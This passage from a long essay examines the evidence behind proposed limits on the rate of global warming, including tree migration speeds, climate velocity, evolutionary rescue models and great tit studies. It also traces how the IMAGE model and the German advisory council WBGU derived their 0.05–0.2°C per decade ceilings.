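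where $C$ is the speed, $T$ is the generation time, $u$ measures how widely seed scatters and $R_0$ is now the number of surviving offspring per adult. To match the DNA evidence, a red maple needs offspring in the order of a thousand, which is high but conceivable during rapid growth. Matching the high pollen speeds takes about a hundred thousand.

Evidence from two American species, beech and maple, does not justify halving every migration speed in the literature. McLachlan and colleagues report that DNA from trees in Europe and Japan is consistent with the pollen maps there, and many European trees seem to have come from distant refuges around the Mediterranean and the Caucasus. But Roberts and Hamann (2016) warn more generally that scarce fossils and hidden refuges may have led researchers to overestimate how well species can migrate.

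The table converts each speed into a warming rate, on the assumption that 1°C moves climate zones by 100 km.

| Evidence | Speed (km per century) | Tolerable warming (°C per decade) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed needed to obtain the AGGG's limit | 100 | 0.1 |
| Fastest trees in Britain, from pollen (Street and colleagues) | 70 | 0.07 |
| Europe and North America, from pollen (Clark and colleagues) | 15–50 | 0.015–0.05 |
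| Colonisation of Glacier Bay (Clark and colleagues) | 30–40 | 0.03–0.04 |
| Beech and hemlock, from pollen (Davis) | 20–25 | 0.02–0.025 |
| Beech and red maple, minimum from DNA (McLachlan and colleagues) | 8–9 | 0.008–0.009 |
| Hardwoods, from local seed scatter alone (Clark and colleagues) | 0.1–3 | 0.0001–0.003 |

Almost every row gives a limit below 0.1°C, and the mild warming of the early twentieth century would have exceeded several of them. Yet trees did not start to vanish. A species that falls behind loses land gradually, and how much that matters depends on how much land it has. If the climate moves 100 km per century and a tree follows at 20 km, the suitable range it occupies shrinks by 80 km per century, ignoring adults that survive where it has become too hot. A tree whose range is 1,000 km deep from north to south would last over 1,200 years, but one confined to a strip 50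 km deep would lose all of it in about 60. The formula gives the rate of warming at which a species begins to lag, which is much lower than the rate at which it is in danger.

### Whether the climate set the pace

All these speeds may also underestimate how fast trees can migrate. The trees may simply have been keeping pace with the climate, in which case they might have migrated faster if it had changed faster.

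The ice age ended slowly enough for this to be plausible. *Climate Change*, a page from the US Geological Survey, puts the warming at about 5°C over 5,000 to 10,000 years, or 0.5 to 1°C per thousand years. At 100 km per degree, a given temperature moved north at 50 to 100 metres per year. The DNA-based speed of 80 to 90 metres per year falls inside that range. The pollen-based speeds are higher, but the warming was uneven, and trees may have moved faster when it sped up. Clark and colleagues report rapid migrations in response to climate changes that lasted only 10 to 100 years.

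A population with fat-tailed dispersal should speed up as it spreads, but the speeds measured from pollen fell over the Holocene. Clark and colleagues therefore suspect that slow climate change held the trees back. The pollen speeds are also high for nearly all species, including those with heavy seeds or long generations. This too suggests that climate was the constraint, because these species should have lagged if dispersal had limited migration. McLachlan and colleagues instead attribute the uniformly high speeds to pollen often recording small populations growing denser, rather than trees arriving for the first time.

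However, some trees were clearly delayed. Davis found that beech became established in Wisconsin about 1,000 years after it had settled across Lake Michigan in the state of Michigan. Clark and colleagues list the lake among the barriers that seem to have hindered migrating trees little. Both descriptions can be true, since 1,000 years is a short delay in a 15,000-year record. The same delay would be far too long for a forest that has to move within a century.

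Contemplative Mammoth sums up the early pollen work by saying that trees seemed to have migrated "fast enough". That is a reasonable reading over thousands of years, but it shows only that trees could follow warming of around 0.01°C per decade, not that they could follow warming ten times as fast. Where trees kept up, their past speed gives a lower limit on how fast they can migrate. The upper limit has to come from other evidence, mainly studies of seeds and seedlings. Those studies suggest that red maple and beech spread slowly, so these two species probably can't migrate much faster than they did in the past. Whether trees whose seeds travel with birds or storm winds can do so remains an open question.

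### How far away one degree is

The temperature gradient varies far more than the choice between 100 and 150 km suggests, though it seems the easier half of the formula because it can be measured with a thermometer and a map.

Street and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that temperature falls by 3°C over a 500-metre climb, as much as over about 250 km towards the pole. To offset 1°C of warming, a species must therefore move 83 km towards the pole on flat ground or 167 metres uphill. On a slope that rises one metre in every ten, that climb covers a horizontal distance of 1.7 km. A tree species migrating at 85 metres per year would need about 20 years to move that far up the slope, but nearly 1,000 years to move 83 km across flat ground. It could therefore keep up with warming of 0.5°C per decade on the slope and 0.01°C per decade on flat ground.

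Scott Loarie and colleagues mapped this contrast for the whole world in *The velocity of climate change* (2009). Under a mid-range emissions scenario, they calculated a global mean climate velocity of 0.42 km per year for the twenty-first century. The mean was 0.08 km per year in tropical and subtropical coniferous forests, which grow largely in mountains, and 1.26 km per year in flooded grasslands, which are very flat.

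These figures make it possible to run the calculation again with real terrain. The scenario warms the world by roughly 0.3°C per decade. A species that spreads 0.2 km per year, about as fast as Davis's beech and hemlock, could keep up with the mean climate velocity if the warming slowed to about 0.14°C per decade. In the mountain forests it could stand about 0.75°C, and in the flooded grasslands only about 0.05°C. (This ignores the fact that some regions warm faster than others.)

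The middle figure, 0.14°C, is close to the AGGG's limit only by coincidence, since the experts of 1987 had no such map. It is higher than 0.02°C because the mean velocity implies that one degree is typically about 14 km away, rather than 100 km. A global ceiling of 0.14°C would still be too high for plains species to keep up, and would hold mountains to a fifth of the rate the formula allows there. Using a different average would not solve this, since any single limit would be too high for the plains or lower than necessary for the mountains.

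The generous figure for mountains should also be treated with caution, because climate velocity measures only the first move a species must make, not whether a continuous route exists. A species that follows its climate uphill has less land as it climbs, and none once that climate moves above the summit. In hilly country, a nearby cool spot may warm past the species' limit a few decades later, and the next one may lie across a valley that is already too hot.

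Species also have to follow rainfall and soil moisture, which Street and colleagues write are more important than temperature for the survival of many species. The European beech, for example, reaches its southern limit where annual rainfall drops below 600 mm. If rainfall and temperature patterns shift in different directions, land with the right temperature may be too dry for beech, and the formula does not account for this.

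### What species have done since the warming began

Since the 1980s ecologists have been able to observe range shifts directly instead of inferring them from sediment. Parmesan and Yohe (2003) combined evidence on more than 1,700 species and found range shifts that averaged 6.1 km per decade towards the poles, or 6.1 metres per decade uphill. If temperature falls by 1°C for every 100 km towards the poles, the poleward shift keeps pace with about 0.06°C of warming per decade. The uphill shift keeps pace with only about 0.04°C, even though cooler ground is much closer in the mountains. A later synthesis, which Contemplative Mammoth compares with this one, found a poleward shift of 16.9 km per decade, enough to keep pace with 0.17°C of warming per decade.

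The two averages differ by a factor of almost three, which is about enough to move the limit from well below the AGGG's to well above it. Neither average measures capacity, because both mix species that are moving as fast as they can with others that have had no need to move. Much of the evidence also concerns birds and insects, which can fly to new habitat.

The evidence for trees looks worse. R&D World's *More than half of eastern U.S. tree species* describes a survey of 92 species in over 43,000 forest plots across 31 states. Warm zones had moved north by up to 100 km in some parts of the region, but the researchers found no consistent sign that trees were spreading most where the climate had changed most. Seed size and means of dispersal did not predict which species responded. Clark, one of the researchers, said the results "do not inspire confidence" that trees were tracking the change.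 But the results do not prove that trees cannot track it, because a sapling that germinated north of the old range in 1990 may not yet have borne seed. A few decades are about one generation for many trees, so it is hard to measure their migration speed over that period.

Jonathan Lenoir and colleagues found in a 2020 synthesis that marine species were shifting polewards at about 59 km per decade, over five times as fast as species on land. The sea has fewer obstacles, and many marine animals drift as larvae or swim long distances. Temperature also changes more gradually across open water than across hills, so marine species have to go farther for the same degree of cooling. A rate limit based on fish would be very different from one based on trees.

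In a 2024 review, Jake Lawlor and colleagues found that only about three in five documented range shifts were in the directions expected from warming, which are polewards, uphill or into deeper water. In the rest, the species had stayed put or moved the opposite way. Some were probably following rainfall, and others were responding to hunting, farming or new competitors. Comparing migration speed with climate velocity means little for these species, because warming does not determine where they move.

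The IPCC's 2014 report on impacts compared the maximum speeds at which trees, other plants, mammals, insects and freshwater molluscs can move with the climate velocities projected under several emissions pathways. Trees were among the slowest. The report concluded, with medium confidence, that many species would be unable to keep up during this century under the middle and high pathways, and that the lowest pathway would cause fewer problems. This comparison uses the evidence better than a single limit for all of nature, because it shows which groups would fall behind at each rate. However, it relies on the same uncertain estimates of speed and leaves out populations that can survive where they are by evolving.

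### Farmland, roads and felled forests

The trees that followed the retreating ice crossed a continent with hardly any farms. In its 1990 scientific report, the IPCC observed that settlements and highways now stand in the way, and it advised caution in applying past migration speeds to the future. Fischlin, Midgley and colleagues (2007) were much firmer in the IPCC chapter *Ecosystems, their properties, goods and services*, judging with very high confidence that land use and habitat fragmentation were very likely to impede migration.

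Roads don't stop jays from carrying acorns, so human land use hinders tree migration mostly indirectly. Davis pointed out that people had destroyed many of the outlying colonies from which a species would spread, and that logging had reduced the number of trees producing seed. These losses are serious when dispersal is fat-tailed, because the species then spreads mainly from outlying colonies. Farmland also prevents new colonies from forming, since a seed that travels 5 km and lands in a maize field will not grow into a tree.

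How much habitat loss slows a species depends on the model. If four-fifths of the landscape becomes unsuitable, a tree leaves only a fifth as many successful offspring. In Skellam's equation, with its ten million seeds, this slows the species by about 5%. In the approximation that McLachlan and colleagues use, speed varies with the square root of the number of offspring, so the species slows by 55%. Neither calculation allows for gaps too wide to cross. The larger reduction is more believable because only models with fat tails come close to the observed speeds. It would also cut the tolerable rate of warming by 55%.

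Barriers to migration have wiped out species before, even when the climate was changing slowly by present standards. Sweet gum, magnolia, hemlock and the tulip tree once grew all around the northern hemisphere. According to Street and colleagues, they survived the ice ages in North America but died out in Europe, presumably because the Alps, the Pyrenees and the Mediterranean blocked their way south.

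People can also carry seeds. Street and colleagues expected climate zones to move 200 to 300 km in a century, a distance a lorry can cover in an afternoon. Migration speed may therefore hardly limit timber trees that foresters already plant by the million. But few people will move woodland herbs, which Davis thought were in danger of extinction because they disperse even less efficiently than trees, or the fungi and beetles that live among them.

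## How fast populations can adapt without moving

A woodland herb that cannot spread to cooler ground may still survive where it grows if its population adapts fast enough to the new climate. The evolutionary biologists Michael Lynch and Russell Lande published the standard model of such adaptation in 1993, a few years after the AGGG had settled on 0.1°C per decade. Reinhard Bürger and Lynch extended the model and tested it with simulations in 1995.

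### A best value that keeps moving

The model follows one measurable trait, such as the date on which a bird lays its first egg. Individuals differ in the trait, one value is best for survival, and an individual's chances fall the further it is from that value. As the climate warms, the best value moves by a steady amount $k$ each generation, and the population's average trails behind it by a gap $L$. The population then grows each generation at the rate

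$$r - \frac{\gamma L^2}{2}$$

where $r$ is its growth rate when the average sits exactly on the best value, and $\gamma$ is the strength of selection, meaning how steeply survival drops on either side. Doubling the gap therefore quadruples the loss of growth. The gap also drives evolution, because individuals nearer the best value leave more offspring. The average moves by $G\gamma L$ per generation, where $G$ is the genetic variance, the part of the trait's variation that offspring reliably inherit.

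At first the gap is small, selection is weak and the average moves more slowly than the best value. The gap widens, which strengthens selection, until the two move at the same speed. At that point $G\gamma L = k$, so the gap is $k/(G\gamma)$ and the growth rate is

$$r - \frac{k^2}{2G^2\gamma}$$

The critical rate of environmental change is the value of $k$ at which this reaches zero and the population can only just replace itself:

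$$k_c = G\sqrt{2r\gamma}$$

Bürger and Krall (2004), in *Quantitative-Genetic Models and Changing Environments*, write the same result as $V_G\sqrt{2(\ln b)/V_S}$, where $b$ is the number of offspring per individual and $V_S$ measures the width of the range of tolerable trait values. The two versions match if $r = \ln b$ and $\gamma = 1/V_S$. The match is approximate because some individuals have other trait values even when the population is centred on the best one, so $r$ is slightly below $\ln b$.

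Doubling the genetic variance doubles the critical rate, while doubling $r$ or $\gamma$ raises it by only about 41%. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, explain that stronger selection helps because weak selection lets the population fall far behind the best trait value before evolution speeds up, and by then every individual has low fitness. But very strong selection is also harmful, since it kills many individuals even in a stable climate and uses up genetic variance.

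### A worked example

If the trait is measured in standard deviations, its total variance is 1. With $G = 0.3$, $r = 0.1$ per generation and $\gamma = 1/21$, the critical rate is $0.3 \times \sqrt{0.2/21}$, or about 0.029 standard deviations per generation.

The equivalent rate of warming depends on how far the best value moves per degree. If it moves 0.5 standard deviations per °C, the population can keep up with about 0.06°C of warming per generation. For a species with a one-year generation, that is about 0.6°C per decade, twice the recent pace of global warming. For a tree with a thirty-year generation, it is 0.02°C per decade, a fifth of the AGGG's ceiling. These inputs are all illustrative and don't describe any particular species.

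The thirtyfold difference comes entirely from generation time and depends on holding $r$ at 0.1 per generation for both species. If the tree population could instead grow by about 10% a year, $r$ would be 3 per generation and the limit would rise to about 0.11°C per decade. This is close to the AGGG's figure but not reassuring, because at that limit the average tree would be 11 standard deviations from the best value, far outside any range in which biologists have checked the model.

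A further problem with applying the formula to trees is that, with these inputs, the gap takes about 70 generations, or 2,100 years, to get most of the way to its steady size. Over a century or two the tree hardly evolves, and the gap is roughly 0.5 standard deviations per degree of warming. Population growth stops when the gap reaches about two standard deviations, which takes a little over 4°C of warming. At the recent 0.27°C per decade, fourteen times the tree's critical rate, that would take about 160 years. If the warming stopped at 2°C, the population would keep growing no matter how quickly the warming had happened.

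The critical rate is therefore a limit on warming that continues indefinitely. A short-lived species can reach its steady gap within a human lifetime, so the formula is a reasonable guide to what happens to it this century. The formula is a much less useful guide for trees, whose slowness was the original reason for proposing a rate limit.

### Estimates from real populations

Bürger and Krall conclude that even large populations cannot survive for long if the best value of a trait shifts by on the order of 10% of a standard deviation or more per generation. Populations of up to a few hundred are almost certain to die out at a few percent per generation. Kopp and Matuszewski treat 10% as a rule of thumb, because the true limit varies with the strength of selection, the heritability of the trait and the size of the population. Genetic variance can grow once the best value starts to shift,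 by up to four times in populations with an effective size above 5,000, but the increase may come too late.

Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025), in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, put the typical limit lower. They simulated about 120,000 populations, taking most inputs from surveys of wild species. Only 5% kept pace with the best trait value as it moved over the full 240,000 generations, at a median rate of about 3% of a standard deviation per generation. These survivors had unusually high mutation rates, and correcting for that lowered the median to 1.9%. The critical-rate formula, applied to the same survivors, gave a median of 2.2%, with the middle half between 0.8 and 5.6%.

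Climate policy does not require a species to keep adapting for 240,000 generations, but a less strict requirement raises the limit only modestly. Kopp and Matuszewski calculated how much faster the change could be if a population only had to stay above 50 individuals for 50 generations. The limit rose by about 30% in large populations and hardly at all in small ones.

Traits can change much faster than this when selection removes a large share of the population. Breeders have shifted the number of bristles on fruit flies by about 0.2 standard deviations per generation for more than 75 generations. Such experiments typically remove 80 to 95% of the animals each generation and then restore the numbers artificially. During a drought, the average beak size in one population of Darwin's finches increased by 0.66 standard deviations, but 85% of the birds died. The number of deaths a wild population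 can replace usually limits how fast it can adapt, and a fast observed change may be a sign that the population is in trouble.

### Why adjustment within a lifetime may run out

In *Keeping up with a warming world* (2008), the ecologist Marcel Visser argued that the maximal rate of adaptation, if biologists could establish it, would set an upper limit on how fast temperatures can rise without loss of biodiversity. He proposed measuring heritability and selection in wild populations, predicting their rate of adaptation under different climate scenarios, and then estimating which populations would fail.

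Visser held that the rate of evolution would limit how fast populations can adapt, even though individuals can adjust within their lifetimes, which biologists call phenotypic plasticity. A bird that lays earlier in a warm spring is following an inherited rule that uses early-spring temperature as a cue for when to lay. Natural selection shaped that rule in the old climate, when the cue predicted the food supply well. If early and late spring warm at different speeds, the rule gives the wrong date, and only evolution can correct it. Learning doesn't solve this, because offspring do not inherit what their parents learned. Mothers' influence on their young also relies on cues that the new climate makes unreliable. Immigrants from warmer places can help by bringing in different genes, which is also evolution.

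This is convincing about the long run, but how long plasticity can sustain a population is an empirical question, and the answer greatly affects the limit. Luis-Miguel Chevin and colleagues added plasticity to the model in *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment*. If the best value moves by $B$ per degree and individuals adjust by $b$ per degree, evolution only has to supply the difference. In the worked example $B$ is 0.5. If $b$ were 0.4, both limits would be five times as high, at about 3°C per decade for the one-year species and 0.1°C for the tree. The limit rises without bound as $b$ approaches $B$, which is a reason to be careful with the formula there.

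### Great tits and caterpillars

The great tit, a common European songbird, is probably the best-studied case. Its chicks eat caterpillars, which are abundant for only a short time each spring. *Recent natural variability in global warming weakened phenological mismatch* (Visser, Lindner and colleagues, 2021) analysed records from 1973 to 2020 for a Dutch population with about 450 nest boxes. It measured the mismatch between the date when caterpillars peak and the date when the chicks need most food, taken as 33 days after the first egg.

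The birds laid 0.25 days earlier each year on average, or about 12 days over the whole period. Their laying date follows temperatures between 11 March and 20 April, whereas the caterpillars respond to a different part of spring, which at first warmed faster. The mismatch grew until about 1998, and selection increasingly favoured early layers. Then warming slowed in the part of spring that affects the caterpillars. The caterpillar peak stopped advancing while the birds went on laying earlier, so the mismatch shrank and selection weakened. Visser and colleagues project that the mismatch will grow again in the coming decades.

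In 2013 Phillip Gienapp and colleagues applied the critical-rate formula to this Dutch population. Kopp and Matuszewski report that Gienapp's team found even mild warming would shift the best laying date at nearly the fastest rate the population could sustain. When the team added plasticity to the model, it implied that faster warming would make survival easier. They attributed this result to their temperature measure, which became a worse guide to the best laying date as the climate warmed.

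The songbird population had not yet shrunk because, according to *Climate change disrupts songbird's timing without impacting population size (yet)* (2013), density dependence was delaying a decline. When fewer chicks fledge, the survivors face less competition, so a larger share of them live to breed. The basic model leaves out this effect and may therefore predict decline too early.

The rate of warming that British great tits can tolerate depends heavily on plasticity. *Quantitative assessment of the importance of phenotypic plasticity in adaptation* used long-term records from Wytham Woods, near Oxford, and found little risk of extinction under projected warming, provided that the birds kept adjusting as they had. Pagel and colleagues give the predicted limits as nearly 5°C per decade with plasticity and 0.28°C without it. The lower limit is almost exactly the present rate of global warming.

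Observations so far favour the optimistic reading. According to *Phenological plasticity enables thermal homeostasis in a wild bird population*, great tits came to breed 16.5 days earlier over six decades, which offset almost 2°C of warming. But this doesn't show that the same response will work at 4°C. Simmonds, Cole and colleagues modelled great tits and caterpillars under projected warming and found that plasticity kept breeding matched to the caterpillar peak at first, then fell short. Evolution sped up but could not make up the difference. According to the University of Oxford's *Climate change and mistiming*, rapid extinction became inevitable in their projections once the birds bred 24 days after the caterpillar peak, even in populations that had looked stable.

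Laying date also evolves more slowly than the basic formula implies, because only females lay eggs. *Evolutionary rescue from climate change* therefore halves the response to selection, which would halve the critical rate in the worked example.

### Whether other species keep pace

The main test across species is *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient* (2019), for which Viktoriia Radchuk and colleagues reviewed 10,090 abstracts and extracted data from 71 studies. Most of the usable evidence concerned birds. Warming had brought forward the timing of events such as breeding, and for some species the shift was adaptive. But selection still consistently favoured earlier timing, so the birds had not shifted their timing far enough. The team used a theoretical model to estimate the effect of this lag and concluded that it might already threaten the persistence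 of some species.

Selection for earlier timing can continue even in a population that is not in danger. In the model, every population that follows a moving optimum lags behind it, including one that will survive indefinitely. The danger depends on the size of the lag and on how far the population's growth rate can fall before it starts to shrink, both of which are hard to measure in the wild. In Dutch great tits, selection weakened for two decades when the weather changed, so conclusions about a species may also depend on the years studied.

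Pagel and colleagues later examined 37 populations, nearly all of them birds, from an earlier meta-analysis. In 25 of them timing had advanced, at a median of 2.2% of a standard deviation per year. With generations of two to four years, that is 4 to 9% per generation, above the 2 to 4% that they consider sustainable. However, the populations with the longest records had changed more slowly, and the trend suggested a long-run rate of roughly 2 to 4%. Some or all of the change may be plastic rather than evolved, in which case comparing it with a limit on evolution is of little use. Pagel and colleagues cite a review that found no direct evidence that birds' timing had evolved in response to the present warming.

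Such small rates are hard to detect. Kopp and Matuszewski calculate that a 50% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two populations requires almost 800 individuals from each. In a population with an effective size of 1,000 and a heritability of one half, chance alone shifts the genetic average by about 0.025 standard deviations per generation, which is as large as the limit.

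### A different limit for every species

The table converts the range that Pagel and colleagues obtained from the formula into degrees per decade. The conversion assumes, as in the worked example, that the best value moves 0.5 standard deviations per °C and that plasticity contributes nothing.

| Generation time | Lower quartile (°C per decade) | Median (°C per decade) | Upper quartile (°C per decade) |
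|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.16 | 0.44 | 1.1 |
| 2 years | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| 10 years | 0.016 | 0.044 | 0.11 |
| 30 years | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.037 |

The highest figure is about 200 times the lowest. The true spread must be wider, because a quarter of the simulated survivors lie beyond each end of this range and real species also differ in plasticity. Pagel and colleagues think most species with generations longer than three or four years will struggle to keep up. That would include most trees and many large mammals, but few insects.

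Populations of the same species can also differ in how fast they adapt. *Slow and population specific evolutionary response to a warming environment* describes a laboratory experiment in which fruit flies from southern Europe reproduced better in the warmth after 39 generations, but not after 22. Flies from higher latitudes did not improve. Trees would need more than a thousand years to go through 39 generations.

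The models also disagree on the scale. In *Modelling Ecosystem Adaptation and Dangerous Rates of Global Warming*, Millington, Cox and colleagues (2019) estimate that the dangerous rate lies between 1 and 8°C per lifetime, depending on how quickly new variants arise. For an organism that lives 30 years, this is 0.3 to 2.7°C per decade, about seventy times the figures in the last row of the table. Their imaginary species is very robust. It can grow ten times as fast as it dies, and by their equations its growth in open space would still replace deaths up to 13°C from its best temperature. The models do agree that fast warming favours microbes over trees.

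A ceiling of 0.1°C per decade would be stricter than necessary for a typical species with a two-year generation, but more than twice the rate that a typical species with a ten-year generation could keep up with by evolution alone. Biologists could use these models to estimate how many species would fall behind at each rate of warming if they had measured genetic variance, growth and plasticity in enough species. So far they have measured these in only a few, mostly birds that nest in boxes.

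## Models that turned a warming rate into allowed emissions

Because such measurements were lacking, modellers in the Netherlands worked with whole types of vegetation, such as boreal forest or savanna, instead of single species. Their computer model, IMAGE, which the institute RIVM developed, links emissions to climate and climate to vegetation. Researchers used it to estimate how much vegetation would keep up with a given rate of warming and which emissions would keep the warming slow enough.

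### How IMAGE counts the vegetation that adapts

*Analysing changes in ecosystems for different levels of climate change* (Leemans and Eickhout, 2003) describes how the IMAGE model calculates where warming would change ecosystems. The model divides the land into half-degree cells, about 55 km from north to south. For each cell, it adds the local changes in temperature and rainfall that go with a given rise in global mean temperature to the present climate. It then uses frost, growing season and moisture to work out which plants could live there, and assigns the cell to one of 14 ecosystem types, from ice to tropical forest. If the type differs from today's, the cell counts as impacted.

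The steps so far assume that plants move instantly. IMAGE then calculates how far the new vegetation would have to travel to reach each impacted cell and compares that distance with the vegetation's rate of spread, which is high for grasses and low for trees. If the plants can arrive in time, the cell counts as adapted.

Forests in the model spread by at most about 100 km per century, the ceiling that Davis gave for common trees in 1989. IMAGE therefore maps the consequences of the old migration evidence but does not test it. If trees spread at the 8 or 9 km per century that DNA suggests for beech and red maple, far fewer forest cells would adapt. However, the size of the cells may lead the model to underestimate adaptation, because a single cell can contain a whole mountainside where trees need to move only a kilometre or two to reach cooler ground.

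The vegetation type changes on 10.4% of the land with 1°C of warming, 15.9% with 2°C and 21.9% with 3°C. These totals hardly depend on which climate model is used, but there are large differences between regions. Only 53% of the wooded tundra stays the same at 1°C and 27% at 3°C, whereas more than 91% of tropical forest and woodland stays the same even at 3°C. The tropical figure depends partly on an assumption that plants use water more efficiently when the air holds more carbon dioxide. Almost half of the change at 3°C has already happened at 1°C, so the totals do not indicate a threshold in this range.

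Leemans and Eickhout found that 50% of the impacted ecosystems could adapt within a century at 0.1°C per decade, but only 30% at 0.3°C. In the version they published in 2004, the figures for impacted forests are lower, at 36% and 17%. These percentages are shares of the impacted land, and most land is not impacted, so they make the AGGG's limit of 0.1°C per decade look more dangerous than shares of all land would. A 2007 press account gave the same results as shares of all ecosystems, with about 5% failing to adapt at the slower rate and 15% at the faster one.

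| Average warming per decade | Land where the vegetation type changes | Share of that land that adapts | Share of all land that adapts | Share of all land that fails to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1°C | 10.4% | 50% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 0.3°C | 21.9% | 30% | 6.6% | 15.3% |

Leemans and Eickhout write that adaptation capacity "rapidly declines" as warming speeds up, which is correct for the share of the affected area that adapts. The total area that adapts suggests something different, because it is slightly larger at the faster rate. The share falls because the area that needs new vegetation more than doubles. This is roughly what one would expect if vegetation could take over a fairly fixed area in a century, however fast the climate changed.

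### A rate that was really a level

A more serious problem with using these results to set a rate limit is that Leemans and Eickhout never modelled the same total warming at different rates. They divided the warming reached in 2100 by ten decades, so 0.1°C per decade always means 1°C in total and 0.3°C per decade always means 3°C. The results therefore fit equally well with the view that only total warming matters. To separate the effect of the rate from that of the total, the modellers would have had to compare, say, 2°C over one century with 2°C over two.

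Another of their results partly provides such a comparison. When they continued the simulations past the first century without further warming, the adapted share rose only slowly. In those runs, plants had two centuries to reach ground that had become suitable in the first. If the same warming had been spread over both centuries, the ground would have become suitable later, so plants could not have occupied more of it by the end. Halving the rate would apparently have done little to raise the final share of adapted land in IMAGE. It would still have kept existing forests in a tolerable climate for longer, but a count of adapted cells does not include that benefit.

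Rob Swart, who had edited the Stockholm volume with Rijsberman, used the same migration routine with colleagues in 1998. Leemans and Eickhout report that Swart's team found that grassland and desert vegetation adapted quickly, but that most forests could adapt to the changes simulated for the twenty-first century only if warming stayed below 0.05°C per decade, half the AGGG's figure. The two sets of IMAGE results are compatible, because at 0.1°C per decade about half of all impacted vegetation adapts in time, but well under half of the impacted forest does. The 0.05°C limit is meant to let most forests adapt, and protecting nine-tenths of them would require a lower one.

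In *Extreme weather*, a 2004 report for the conservation organisation WWF, Leemans and van Vliet adopted a policy target of 0.05°C per decade and a limit of 1.5°C on total warming. They argued that plants and animals had responded more strongly than expected from the 0.7°C of warming by then, and that heatwaves, droughts and other extremes explained the difference. This argument is a reason to distrust forecasts based on average temperature, and perhaps to lower the limit on total warming. But it includes no new estimate of how fast forests can move, so their rate limit still depended on Swart's simulations.

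Leemans and van Vliet acknowledged that warming had already exceeded their limit of 0.05°C per decade during the twentieth century. If warming had slowed to that rate in 2004, it would have taken another 160 years to reach 1.5°C, so in practice only their rate limit would have mattered until the 2160s.

### Working backwards from guardrails

IMAGE could estimate the damage from a chosen rate of warming, but a government also needs to know how much it may emit. The usual approach was to run a few emissions scenarios through a climate model and check whether the results were acceptable. This can take many attempts, and every scenario may prove unacceptable. Economists instead expressed the costs of climate change and of emission cuts in the same units and calculated the cheapest policy. Their method requires people to agree first on what a species or a human life is worth.

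The German researchers behind the tolerable windows approach wanted to avoid both problems. People first set guardrails, and a policy that crosses one cannot make up for it by doing well in other respects. A model then calculates every emissions path that stays within all the guardrails. People choose among those paths by negotiation or by a further test such as cost. In *The Tolerable Windows Approach* (1999), Petschel-Held, Schellnhuber and colleagues argue that governments usually make environmental agreements in much the same way. Under the Montreal Protocol, for example, countries agreed to limit ozone-destroying chemicals without a detailed calculation of costs and benefits.

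WBGU first used the method in *Szenario zur Ableitung globaler CO2-Reduktionsziele und Umsetzungsstrategien* (1995), a statement for the first conference of the climate treaty's members, in Berlin. The council derived its limit on total warming from the principle of preserving Creation, and its limit on the rate of warming from the principle of avoiding unreasonable costs.

To set a limit on total warming, the council looked at the range of global mean temperature in the recent geological past, which it thought had shaped today's ecosystems. Temperatures ran from 10.4°C in the last ice age to 16.1°C in the warm period before it. The council widened this range by 0.5°C at each end, so the upper limit became 16.6°C. That is 2°C above the 14.6°C it took as the pre-industrial temperature. The council estimated that the world had already reached 15.3°C, which left 1.3°C of further warming.

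### Where 0.2°C per decade came from

*Tolerable Windows and Safe Landing Approaches*, part of the IPCC's 2001 report on mitigation, describes both of the council's limits as "based on geohistorical arguments", but only the 2°C limit was. The limit of 0.2°C per decade came from an estimate of economic damage.

Economists whom the council consulted or read thought that climate costs of 3 to 5% of world output every year would seriously disrupt society. The council took 5% as the highest bearable cost, noting for comparison that about 5% of Germany's output was then going from west to east each year after reunification. Most published estimates put the cost of a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1 to 2% of world output. In the council's climate models, such a doubling meant warming of about 0.2°C per decade. The estimates left out droughts, floods and storms, as well as interactions with other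 environmental damage such as soil degradation. The council judged that, with these included, warming of 0.2°C per decade could well cost 5% of world output.

The last step multiplies the published costs by between two and a half and five, and the council gave no calculation for it. The council also assumed that costs rise with the square of the warming rate, so the effect of the adjustment can be calculated. If warming of 0.2°C per decade cost 2% of output, costs would reach 5% at 0.32°C per decade, or at 0.45°C if the 0.2°C rate cost only 1%. If the council had kept its adjusted cost but set the maximum tolerable cost at 3%, the limit would have been 0.15°C per decade.

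The published estimates also gave the cost of a doubled level of carbon dioxide, rather than the cost of a rate of warming. The council converted one to the other by spreading the warming over the time the doubling would take. The IMAGE results presented the same difficulty for vegetation.

WBGU called its assumptions about damage an "educated guess", especially the link between 0.2°C per decade and 5%, and offered a second argument that did not rely on economics. A commission of the German parliament had concluded that ecosystems would probably struggle above 0.1°C per decade. If natural systems were twice as flexible as usually assumed, the limit would be 0.2°C. WBGU gave no evidence that they were. It deliberately made every assumption generous so that nobody could dismiss the resulting emission cuts as pessimistic. This is a sensible way to show that some action is necessary, but it makes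 0.2°C per decade a poor estimate of what forests can tolerate.

Eight years later, WBGU (2003) confirmed that the figure had rested on the 5% ceiling. It called the limit on total warming primary and the limit on the rate secondary. It wrote that little new research had appeared on the rate, whose scientific basis remained less robust. It kept the 0.2°C rate limit as a precaution, now specifying an average over several decades.

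### A rate limit that shrinks

The council did not think that ecosystems and societies could stand 0.2°C per decade all the way to 2°C. It expected their ability to adapt to decline near the upper edge of the window, rather as a further rise in body temperature is more dangerous to someone who already has a high fever. In the last degree, it therefore multiplied the costs by $1/(T_{max} - T)$, where $T$ is the current temperature and $T_{max}$ is 16.6°C. Keeping the costs below 5% then requires a warming rate of no more than

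$$r_{max} = 0.2\sqrt{T_{max} - T}$$

in degrees per decade. The limit stays at 0.2°C until the world is 1°C warmer than in pre-industrial times. At 1.5°C it has fallen to 0.14°C per decade, at 1.75°C to 0.1°C, and at 2°C it reaches zero.

The shrinking limit delays the earliest permissible arrival at 2°C from about 2060 to about 2110, counting from 1995. The last degree of warming would take 100 years under this limit, compared with 50 at a constant 0.2°C per decade.

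If warming is to stop at 2°C, it must slow down first, because its rate cannot drop from 0.2°C per decade to zero at once. But the council chose the square root for simplicity, without basing it on measurements of how adaptation capacity falls with temperature. A later or steeper decline would have fitted the fever comparison just as well.

### From the window to a quantity of carbon

Petschel-Held and colleagues give the equations that connect the window to emissions. The temperature follows

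$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \mu \ln\frac{C}{C_1} - \alpha\,(T - T_1)$$

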